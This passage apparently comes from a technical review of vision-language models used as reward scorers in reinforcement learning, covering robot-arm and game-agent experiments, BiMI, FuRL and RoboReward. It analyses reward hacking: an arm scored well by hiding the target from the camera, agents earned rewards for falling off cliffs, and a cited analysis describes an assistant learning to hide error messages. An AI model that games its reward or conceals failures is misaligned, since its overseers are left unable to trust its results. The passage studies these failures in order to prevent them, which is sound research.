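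| Minigrid: steer a triangle to a green square | 0% success | 100% (Gemma) |
| Taxi: a small grid-world driving task | 0% | 93% (Gemma) |

Minigrid has so few states that the students could map CLIP's score for all of them. CLIP gave the goal its highest score, but the other positions all scored between about 0.53 and 0.58, with almost no rise toward the goal. The agent flailed because the reward carried so little information, which is a different failure from reward hacking. *MARVL* (2026) similarly criticizes embedding-based rewards for robots for failing to reflect incremental progress, and adds that they expose agents to reward hacking.

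The comparison was slightly unfair to CLIP. The students gave the generative models 10 to 16 example images with hand-chosen rewards, while CLIP had only a tuned prompt. They also used ViT-H-14, one of the smaller CLIP models that had failed to teach a humanoid to kneel in Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments. Still, the generative models performed well enough for the students to use them in the hacking experiment.

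### A reward measured in pixels

In the FetchReach environment, a simulated arm has to move its gripper to a red sphere. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Reach*, the sphere appears at a random point within 15 cm of the gripper's starting position along each axis, and an attempt succeeds if the gripper ends less than 5 cm from it. The standard policy input includes the exact 3-D coordinates of both gripper and target. The students had already solved the task with an ordinary reward, so the arm and the learning algorithm were both capable of it.

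For the VLM reward, Gemma received a rendered image and a prompt to write the negative distance "in pixels" between the gripper and the sphere, so a gap of 10 pixels should earn −10. According to the prompt, if the sphere was not visible, it must be behind the gripper, so the gripper was probably close.

But a distance in pixels is a distance in the picture. If a point lies $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of the camera, it appears at

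$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is a constant of the camera. Doubling both $X$ and $Z$ leaves $u$ unchanged. The same holds for height, so every point on a straight line out from the camera lands on the same pixel.

In this example, the sphere is at $(1.30, 0.80, 0.50)$, in metres, and a hypothetical camera at $(0.60, 0.10, 0.50)$ points straight at it, with $f = 500$.

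| Gripper position | True distance | Distance in the picture | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.30, 0.80, 0.50) | 0 cm | 0 pixels | 0 |
| (1.33, 0.77, 0.50) | 4 cm, a success | 21 pixels | −21 |
| (1.40, 0.90, 0.50) | 14 cm, a failure | 0 pixels | 0 |

The failure gets a perfect score because the gripper is directly behind the sphere as seen from the camera. The gripper would look about 12 percent smaller there than at the sphere, which is some evidence of the error, but the prompt did not include a check for this. A gripper in front of the sphere could also hide it completely, which counted as a good sign under the prompt.

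Fronsdal and colleagues blame Gemma's poor depth perception. The prompt alone could explain much of the result, because even a model that measured pixels perfectly would have rewarded the arm for matching the camera view without reaching the target. The case therefore involves both scorer error and a bad instruction, and a stronger VLM with the same prompt might not have done better.

### Testing the scorer before training

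Before training anything, the students moved the gripper around and measured how well Gemma's scores correlated with the gripper's true closeness to the sphere. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and sphere were separated only in a plane parallel to the screen, about −0.2 when they were separated only in depth, and 0.1 for random positions.

Testing random positions alone would have shown that the score was poor, but not how a policy was likely to exploit it. Varying one direction at a time showed that a policy could drift toward or away from the camera with little effect on its score. This kind of test takes little time compared with 35 hours of training, and it could work for other properties too, such as whether a gripper is touching an object or just next to it. Knowing which properties to vary is the difficult part. Here, the 2017 gripper example gave the students a reason to test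 depth.

### Where the trained arm ended up

They then trained a policy on Gemma's scores and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80 percent of the final positions lay in a corridor running from the camera through the sphere. The arm reached the target in 7 percent of attempts, while a gripper that never moved would succeed about 2 percent of the time, given how the environment places its targets. The report's discussion section gives the arm's success rate as 0 percent, which conflicts with its own results.

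The students call the corridor tight, with a standard deviation of 0.08 units. If that means metres across the corridor, it is not tight, because a motionless gripper would produce errors with a standard deviation of 0.087 on each axis. The correlation of 0.90 between the horizontal errors, in $x$ and $y$, is better evidence of a corridor, since a motionless gripper would give roughly zero. If the errors were equally large on both axes, a correlation of 0.90 means they spread about four times as far along the diagonal, which was the camera's viewing direction, as across it.

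The report also gives correlations with height of 0.39 for $x$ and −0.49 for $y$, and describes both as near zero. These figures are inconsistent with the correlation of 0.90 between $x$ and $y$. If 0.90 and 0.39 are right, the correlation between $y$ and height must lie between −0.05 and 0.75. A dropped minus sign would explain the inconsistency, but it is still a reason not to rely on the exact values. The plots of final positions do not depend on them.

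### Why the same trick worked on people and on Gemma

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when a judge sees only part of what a policy does. Let $s$ be the full course of events, $O(s)$ the part the judge observes, and $G$ the true return. The judge forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and training pushes up

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\,[\,G(s')\,],$$

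which is the return the judge would expect after seeing $O(s)$. Two courses of events that look the same get the same score, however different they are. Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must make the judge overestimate its results more than the best policy would, pay a real cost to make a good impression, or both.

Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide them. The line in Gemma's prompt about an invisible sphere has the same effect. Suppose a judge assigns a 90 percent chance of success whenever the sphere is hidden. Hiding the sphere then earns 0.9 every time, while an attempt in plain view that works 60 percent of the time earns 0.6 on average.

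Lang and colleagues write about human judges, but their argument applies to any judge that observes only part of what happened and fills in the rest. A VLM judging from the camera images has the same limited view a person would. A person who checks Gemma's scores by looking at those images could therefore make the same mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the arm reached the sphere. The students needed the simulator's coordinates to find out whether it had.

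Besides having limited observations, VLMs neglect depth information that they have. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven VLMs which of two objects was closer. In some rendered scenes, the farther object looked larger or sat lower in the picture, as nearer objects usually do. Gemma 4 31B, from the generation after the students' scorer, was right 95 percent of the time when these cues agreed with true depth, but only 33 percent when size was misleading and 47 percent when height in the picture was. Guessing would give 50 percent. Zou and Marttinen also trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vectors for the two objects. In scenes with misleading height, the classifier recovered the correct order 99 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 43 percent of the time.

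More recent models still have this weakness, though less severely. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, all set to low reasoning effort, questions such as whether a cube would fit between two other objects. Their accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower when the flat picture suggested the wrong answer. Borderline cases and hidden contacts caused some of this gap, which was 7 to 29 points without the two affected types of question. In one set of scenes, replacing the picture with a to-scale map from above reduced the gap from 21–35 points to about 5. OpenAI's white lines helped people in a similar way, by making depth easier to judge from the image.

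### Adding a second camera

To address the problem, the students added a second viewpoint. They trained on many copies of the simulation in parallel, rendering half from the front and half from the side. Gemma still received one image at a time, but the standard policy input contains no information about the camera, so the policy had to find positions that scored well on average across both views.

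In the example above, a side camera at $(2.00, 0.10, 0.50)$ would show the 14 cm miss as a gap of 71 pixels and the 4 cm success as no gap. Averaged over the two cameras, the reward is −36 for the miss and −11 for the success, so the success correctly scores higher. Only the sphere's position scores 0 from both cameras, because the two lines of sight cross at no other point.

Success rose from 7 to 41 percent, and the corridor disappeared. The arm ended within 0.12 units of the target in 95 percent of attempts, compared with about 27 percent for a gripper that never moved. With 100 test targets, the rise is too large to be luck in where the spheres appeared, but there were so few training runs that some of it could be variation between runs. The remaining failures look more like imprecision than a new way of exploiting the score. This is plausible because Gemma's scores had a correlation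 of only 0.6 with true closeness, even in the easy directions.

This defence depends on the policy not receiving information about which camera is in use, because with that information it could learn a separate trick for each view. Scoring every moment from both cameras would prevent this, but the designers would then have to choose how to combine the scores.

Averaging a reward model's scores across camera views can be less accurate than using the best view alone. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model trained on robot data on a simulated cube-picking task. Its scores from the best camera had a correlation of 0.79 with the target, but averaging them with scores from the worst camera lowered this to 0.43. The researchers then trained a version that processes both views together. Across four simulated tasks, its error in estimating progress was 41 to 69 percent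 lower than the error from averaging separately scored views. They have not yet trained a policy on these estimates, so it is unknown whether the improvement would hold if a policy learned to exploit errors in them.

### Blind spots that remain

Adding cameras also doesn't help when the score barely changes as the robot makes progress. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) trained the same simulated arm to pick up a cube, using a CLIP-style score averaged over six cameras. Training failed completely when they used one sentence describing the finished task. Success reached about 98 percent when they used separate sentences for approaching, aligning and grasping, with a small learned program to switch between them. The cameras were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the instructions.

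Some failures can't be seen in a still image from any angle. A cup may look securely held and slip a moment later. Google DeepMind has added both camera views and video to its models for judging whether a robot has finished a task. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes combining several camera feeds to deal with hidden objects. Three months later, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported a switch from still images to video to catch spills, slips and misalignments. The newer model sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57 percent accuracy.

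## Game agents rewarded for instructions they had not followed

Longer tasks are harder to score than a single short movement such as reaching for a sphere, because the scorer also has to detect whether the agent carried out each step in the right order. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested VLM rewards on three games with such tasks. The agents often earned rewards for instructions they had not followed, and they scored lower than agents trained without a VLM.

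### Turning a walkthrough into rewards

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game in which the player moves through rooms collecting keys and treasure. The Minigrid task requires touching at least three objects in a set order, across nine rooms. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Huang and colleagues treat all three as sparse-reward tasks, in which the agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal. An agent that starts by acting at random rarely reaches the goal, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

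The researchers therefore added rewards for following a written walkthrough. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote 97 instructions by hand. A pointer marks the current instruction. At each step, the program computes the cosine similarity between that instruction's vector and a vector for the agent's recent behaviour, and adds it to the game's own reward. Once an instruction's similarity rewards add up to a cap, such as 2.0, the pointer moves to the next one.

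This procedure does not check whether the agent followed the instruction. If an irrelevant scene scores 0.2 at every step, an agent can stand there for ten steps, collect the full 2.0 and move on to the next instruction.

The study used two scorers. Pixl2R uses only the current frame, while ELLM- uses changes over the agent's recent trajectory. Both rely on CLIP-style encoders, which the researchers fine-tuned on expert play labelled with the games' internal data. Unfamiliar graphics alone are therefore a less convincing explanation for the errors than they were for CLIP without fine-tuning.

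### State entanglement and composition insensitivity

Huang and colleagues trace many of the false positives to two faults of cosine similarity. One is state entanglement, where behaviour scores well because it resembles the instruction, even though it leads to a different state. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their vectors may lie close together, but taking the wrong pill is a failure.

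Composition insensitivity means that the score does not reflect how the parts of an instruction fit together. Given "tidy the room before leaving", an agent might score well by leaving without tidying, or by leaving and tidying afterwards. The pointer does not prevent this because both parts are in the same instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to settle for the easiest behaviour that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction, and skip harder actions that needed good timing.

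To test for these faults, the researchers took recordings that matched their instructions and altered them in several ways:

- They played the recording backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for instance by changing "do" to "do not do".
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then removed one recording or one instruction.

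The scorers still gave many of the altered pairs high scores, but some of these scores are less of a problem than others. Failing on negation matters less for these agents than failing on order, because a walkthrough seldom tells the player not to do something. When the recording shows two actions but the instruction mentions only the first, a high score is arguably correct, because the agent did follow the instruction.

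### Rewards for falling off cliffs

The researchers also mapped where agents collected VLM rewards during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rewards were spread over much of the room, and agents earned them even for falling off cliffs. In the games without a fixed camera view, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent reached the state described in the instruction. Many rewards were false positives because they came too early. Minigrid also had many false negatives, where the agent fulfilled the instruction but got no reward.

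To measure the effect on learning, Huang and colleagues compared these agents with two others. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no extra reward. The other added DEIR, which gives a bonus for encountering something new and uses no instructions. The score is a type of geometric mean of the success rates on all sub-tasks, so it is higher when success is spread across many of them. With two sub-tasks, an agent that succeeds at each half the time scores 50, while an agent that always succeeds at the first and never at the second scores about 9.

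| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Averaged over the three games, the Pixl2R agent scored 49 percent below the DEIR agent, and the ELLM- agent scored 41 percent below. Both scored below plain PPO in every game, though ELLM- nearly matched it in Montezuma. Adding DEIR's novelty bonus to the VLM reward did not fix the low scores. In Minigrid, DEIR scored 55.5 alone but only 17.3 when combined with Pixl2R.

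### Do false positives do more harm than false negatives?

These scores don't show how much of the damage came from false positives, since the scorers also missed real successes. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives are worse than missed successes. Gumbsch and colleagues assumed the same when they gave correct rejections much more weight than correct acceptances.

The formal argument treats the VLM reward as a heuristic $h(s)$, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from state $s$. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the true value of a state $n$ steps from the goal is $V^*(s) = \gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 50 steps away has a value of 0.61. If the agent gets credit for an instruction it skipped, $h(s)$ might instead be 0.90, the value of a state only 10 steps from the goal. A false negative makes $h(s)$ too low.

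The researchers then use a result by Cheng and colleagues on learning with heuristics. The part of the final policy's shortfall that comes from the heuristic is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\,[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\,[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)]\right).$$

Here $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1, and lower values make training rely more on the heuristic. $\tilde V^*$ is the best value available once the heuristic is part of the reward. The left-hand sum grows when the heuristic is too low along the best policy's path, and the right-hand sum grows when it is too high along the path of the trained policy $\pi$. If the heuristic is suitably pessimistic everywhere, the right-hand sum cannot be positive. A single false positive breaks that condition, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the harm then has no upper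 limit.

That conclusion is too strong for the scores they study. The harm can be unlimited only if the heuristic can grow without limit, and cosine similarity never exceeds 1. If $h$ stays between 0 and 1, both sums have the same cap, $1/(1-\beta\gamma)$, because $\tilde V^*$ already includes the heuristic rewards that the policy collects. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the cap is 1.98. The proof shows that pessimism is safe in one respect, but not that a bounded false positive does more harm than a false negative.

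The argument also holds only if every route to the goal passes through the steps in the walkthrough. But in one of the study's experiments, an agent in Montezuma's Revenge jumped straight to a rope, skipping the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions.

The experiments are better evidence. Huang and colleagues built an oracle, a simulated scorer that reads the game's internal state and makes no mistakes, and then deliberately added errors. One version dropped a given percentage of the true sub-goal rewards. Another gave a one-off reward of 0.1, a tenth of a true reward, in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage than the missing ones.

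The same error rate can produce different amounts of error, however. Suppose a game has 20 sub-goals worth 1 point each and 1,000 irrelevant states. A 10 percent error rate then removes 2 points of true reward but adds 10 points of false reward.

Another experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, avoided this problem and used a different novelty bonus, called RND. The learning speed below is the area under the learning curve, so a larger area means faster learning.

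| Extra reward | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | all failed |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty and rewards for getting near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

An agent rewarded only for novelty gets no reward for following instructions, as if the reward model had missed every success. Such agents learned slightly more slowly than agents with perfect instruction rewards (0.550 compared with 0.608). Both types of false positive slowed learning drastically. When the reward ignored the order of instructions, agents kept pursuing the reward for the final one, "walk left to the door", without the key they needed to open it. When the reward required only getting near a target, agents could earn it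 by falling off a nearby cliff.

But a scorer that missed every success did little harm only because the agent could solve the task with the novelty bonus alone. Without that bonus, perfect instruction rewards raised the success rate from 0 to 100 percent, so a scorer that missed every success would have left the agent at 0 percent.

Research on language models also supports a qualified version of the claim. *TinyV* (2025) proves, under some assumptions about training, that false negatives make each training step less effective. In an extreme test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector with repetitive English words, and both then improved at the task after a delay. But if the checker rejects everything in some subject area, the model gets no useful signal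 there and stops improving. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that measures of reward model quality usually predict the trained model's performance better when they account for how harmful each error is. The harm from a false negative seems to depend mostly on whether the system has another way to earn the reward or learn the task.

### The BiMI reward

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) to reduce false positives, even if that means more false negatives. The binary part replaces the running total of similarity scores with a single reward of 1, which the agent gets only if the similarity reaches a threshold $q$. The agent can therefore no longer build up reward by staying in a scene with a mediocre score.

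To set the threshold, the researchers score a calibration set of recordings that are known to fulfil their instructions. They want at least 90 percent of such recordings to pass. Suppose ten of them score

0.20, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26, 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.33.

Setting $q$ to 0.24 lets nine of the ten pass. In general, $q$ should be near the 10th percentile of the scores. The paper's pseudocode, read literally, puts it near the 90th percentile, which would reject almost nine in ten true successes in a large calibration set. The reward would then be much stricter and would lack the promised guarantee. This discrepancy also makes the method harder to reproduce from the description.

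Even with the right percentile, the guarantee covers only false negatives. If falling off a cliff scores 0.26, it still passes a threshold of 0.24. Measuring how often this happens requires a ground-truth audit. Thresholds can still help, however. *VLAW* (2026) substantially reduced false positives among robot success labels by requiring the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8.

The mutual information part reduces the reward for instructions that pass too often. If the scorer reports that the agent is climbing a ladder whatever the agent does, the report carries little information. Mutual information expresses this as

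$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(l \mid \tau) - \log p(l)],$$

where $p(l \mid \tau)$ is how likely the behaviour $\tau$ is to fulfil instruction $l$, and $p(l)$ is how common that instruction is overall. For more stable training, the researchers drop the logarithms. They then replace $p(l \mid \tau)$ with the yes-or-no result of the threshold test and cut off negative values:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}} = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge q] - p(l),\; 0\big).$$

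The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. To get $p(l)$, the program takes the previous policy's trajectories, finds the share of steps on which each instruction passes the threshold, and divides by the sum of these shares. In this invented example, the shares add up to 40 percent:

| Instruction | Steps that pass | $p(l)$ | Reward when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
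| Climb the ladder | 30% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Jump to the rope | 6% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Take the key | 4% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The ladder instruction, which probably passes by mistake most of the time, now earns a much smaller reward than the key instruction. But the formula uses only frequency, so it also cuts the reward for things the agent needs to do often. If only one instruction ever passes, its $p(l)$ is 1 and its reward is 0, even if every pass is correct.

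### Did BiMI beat novelty alone?

Huang and colleagues mostly report how much BiMI improves on the VLM reward it modifies. Adding both BiMI and DEIR to one such reward, Pixl2R, raised the score by 88 percent in Montezuma and 364 percent in Minigrid. But Pixl2R was a weak baseline, because agents trained with it did worse than agents given no extra reward. Comparing the combination with DEIR alone is a fairer test.

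| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The gain is clear in Montezuma, at 53 percent over DEIR with Pixl2R and 60 percent with ELLM-. The agents also picked up the key in the first room more often, and the rewards for falling off cliffs almost disappeared. They were still far from finishing the game. They trained on 8 million frames, and Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that mastering it takes about a billion.

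In Minigrid, the combination scored only 2.2 points higher than DEIR with Pixl2R and 0.7 points higher with ELLM-. The ELLM- result has a spread of about 6 points, so that difference may not be real.

Without the novelty bonus, BiMI did worse than DEIR in all three games. It did beat plain PPO in Montezuma and Minigrid, where the unmodified VLM rewards had done worse than PPO, so it made a harmful reward mildly useful. In Montezuma, that reward also worked well when combined with the novelty bonus.

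In Crafter, Pixl2R still scored well below plain PPO, which reached 16.8. The frequency penalty is part of the reason, because a player has to keep drinking water to survive. It lowered Pixl2R's score from 10.7 with the binary part alone to 7.95. Even 10.7 is well below PPO's score, probably because of the walkthrough, which would have caused the same problem for a scorer that made no mistakes. The walkthrough gave a fixed list of steps toward mining a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

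### FuRL: retraining the score on successes and failures

BiMI filters the VLM's score but does not improve it. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct the score during training. It uses Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing buttons and opening drawers. As in the games, the task itself gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the VLM's score is an additional reward.

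VLM rewards have been described as fuzzy, meaning roughly right about what a task involves but wrong about details. A robot arm that was supposed to open a door moved its gripper to where it would be once the door was open, without touching the handle, and got stuck there. The final camera image presumably looked much like success, except that the door was still closed. A policy stuck in this way never earns the task reward, which would have shown that its approach was wrong.

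FuRL has a separate remedy for each problem. To improve the score, Fu and colleagues leave the VLM unchanged and add two small networks that adjust its text and image vectors. They train these networks with a ranking loss, which compares an image from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; r(\text{failed}) - r(\text{successful}) + \delta\big).$$

With a margin $\delta$ of 0.1, a failed image scoring 0.30 and a successful one scoring 0.25 give a loss of 0.15. The loss reaches zero once the successful image scores at least 0.1 higher than the failed one. The same loss trains the networks to score later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. Before the first success, the networks rank failed images by how closely each resembles a picture of the goal.

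A second agent takes turns controlling the arm to get it unstuck. This agent learns only from the task reward, so the VLM's mistakes don't affect its training. The turn-taking, which the researchers call relay, stops after enough successes.

| Reward and method | Average success on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| VLM score only | 0% |
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Task reward and unadjusted VLM score | 28% |
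| The same, with relay | 54% |
| FuRL without a goal picture | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the unadjusted score hurt performance overall, as it did in the games. Relay accounts for slightly more of the recovery than the adjusted score does. The improvement was smaller when the goal moved between attempts, with 50 percent success for the task reward alone and 65 percent for FuRL. Every method stayed at 0 percent on inserting a peg and moving an object to a target, which both require the arm to grasp something before moving it.

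Some of FuRL's gain has little to do with the VLM's pretraining. Fu and colleagues tested a version without the pretrained VLM vectors, and it did better than the task reward alone, though worse than full FuRL.

FuRL has an important advantage over calibrating on expert recordings because its failed images come from the policy in training, so the networks learn to give lower scores to whatever the policy is currently doing wrong. However, FuRL needs the simulator to report every success, so it can speed up learning only on tasks that already have a reliable success check.

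### Later tests

FuRL also needs successes to learn from, and on harder tasks it may never achieve any. When Luo and colleagues compared it with their multi-view video method, MVR, on simulated humanoids, FuRL did much worse, which they attribute to the rarity of good attempts. To keep the computation manageable, they had also limited how often FuRL could query the VLM and update its networks, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

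*MARVL* reports higher success than FuRL on eight Meta-World tasks. It also says that BiMI "has not effectively solved the false positive problem", but cites no test of BiMI to support this. BiMI calibrates its reward threshold on true successes, while MARVL sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores from the agent's first 10,000 steps, which it treats as background noise. MARVL's threshold therefore directly limits rewards for aimless behaviour, which BiMI's does not. But a policy can later find failures that score higher than anything it did in those early steps.

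Another approach changes how the score enters the reward. In potential-based shaping, the VLM gives each state a rating $\Phi(s)$, and the agent earns the change in rating from one step to the next, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted payments cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

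If the VLM wrongly rates a cliff edge at 0.8 and the starting point at 0.2, the agent earns about 0.6 by walking to the edge and nothing by staying there, and it loses about 0.6 by walking back. If the rating is set to zero at the end of every attempt, the total of these rewards depends only on the starting point, so even a badly wrong rating cannot change which policy is best.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested this on five robot tasks. Adding a reward learned from a VLM directly to the task reward helped on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. Potential-based shaping sped up learning on all five, though learning was slower and less reliable on the three kitchen tasks. This shaping is guaranteed only to leave the best policy unchanged, and wrong ratings can still make that policy harder to find.

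## Reward models trained specifically to judge robots

Most of the scorers described so far are VLMs trained on general images and text, which seldom teach a model to tell whether a gripper has closed around a handle or stopped just beside it. Several groups have therefore trained VLMs specifically to score robots, using robot videos paired with a score or a ranking. These models take an instruction and a video of the attempt as input, and they are more accurate than general VLMs on recorded video. There is much less evidence on whether they stay accurate when a policy trains against them.

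### Making failures out of successes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that large robot datasets contain few failures, because they exist mainly to teach policies by imitation. Its main source, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. A reward model trained only on these demonstrations could give every training video full marks and usually be right.

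The researchers made examples of failure from these successes without filming anything new. One method pairs the same video with a different instruction. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which counts as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper, or to clean the pot, which counts as no success. The other method cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point and keeps the original instruction.

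Each example gets a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed by the end of the video, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the robot has met every requirement. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans a failure for each score from 1 to 4. A small Qwen3 model then writes the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks them against the scoring rules. This process is too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so Lee and colleagues used its output to train faster scorers.

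They added 7,337 training episodes from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on real tasks, bringing the total to 45,072 examples. They then fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL.

The artificial failures all show a skilled robot. In a relabelled video, the robot does a different task well, and a shortened video ends partway through a good attempt. A policy in training also fails clumsily, for instance by knocking over an object or closing its gripper on air. Only the RoboArena episodes, about 16 percent of the examples, contain such failures.

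Lee and colleagues chose a five-level score after training policies on three simulated tasks with different kinds of reward. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five levels. Policies trained on either progress score succeeded nearly as often as policies trained on ground truth, while those trained on the success-or-failure score did significantly worse. Five levels are also easier for people to label consistently than a continuous scale.

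### The benchmark of recorded episodes

Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 recorded episodes from 14 types of robot, after a person had checked every label. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|.$$

If the correct scores for three videos are 5, 3 and 1 and the model predicts 4, 3 and 3, the error is 1. A model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. The four lowest-ranked models had larger errors.

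| Model | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first, ahead of much larger general models and of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained on robot data. But its accuracy varied widely, with an error of 0.10 on one pick-and-place dataset and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel.

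The overall figure also makes RoboReward look better than the RoboArena figure does. It averages 23 datasets equally, and in 22 of them the failures come from the same relabelling and cutting that produced the training examples. Fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by 0.23 on those 22 datasets, but by only 0.08 on RoboArena, where the failures are natural.

Lee and colleagues also trained a 4B model without artificial failures. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena was 0.797, about the same as before. They conclude that natural failures from one type of robot are too narrow and that artificial ones broaden the model's coverage. This may be true, but the model trained with artificial failures may also just have learned to recognise the kinds of failure that the procedure makes. Training on them did not reduce error on the benchmark's natural failures.

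GPT-5 mini's second place needs similar caution because the model helped produce and check the labels. The people verifying the labels saw its reasoning, and the researchers discarded examples where the person disagreed with the label. However, GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the original scores.

For reinforcement learning, the larger problem is that this measure treats overrating and underrating alike. Suppose two scorers each rate the same ten videos. One gives a 5 to a complete failure that should get a 1, and rates the rest correctly. The other gives a 4 to four successes that should get a 5, and also rates the rest correctly. Both have an average error of 0.4, but only the first gives a policy full reward for failing.

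### Training a real robot on the scores

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks: moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling open a drawer. They started with a policy trained by imitation and improved it with an algorithm called DSRL. The policy turns random noise into actions, and DSRL learns which noise to give it without changing the policy's network. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

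| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Unlike the benchmark, this experiment tests whether a scorer is still useful once a policy trains on it, and RoboReward clearly was. With 20 trials, the difference between 80 and 90 percent is only two successes and could easily be luck. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task, ten successes against two, is harder to attribute to luck. Gumbsch and colleagues cite the study as an example of how robotics papers often report a single training run, so the results could also differ in another run.

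Lee and colleagues looked at some of Gemini's mistakes. The model gave a 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the robot held the monkey above the towel without putting it down. When asked to describe the closed-drawer video, the model wrote that the gripper's fingers had closed around the handle and that the arm had dragged the box. The researchers suggest that the model fills gaps in the evidence with what usually happens.

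A policy that gets full reward for holding the monkey in the air gains nothing by letting go. But the study doesn't report whether the policies trained on Gemini's scores learned such behavior, so their low success could come from hacking or from unreliable rewards. DSRL also allows less hacking than training the whole network would, because the policy can choose only among actions the original network can produce.

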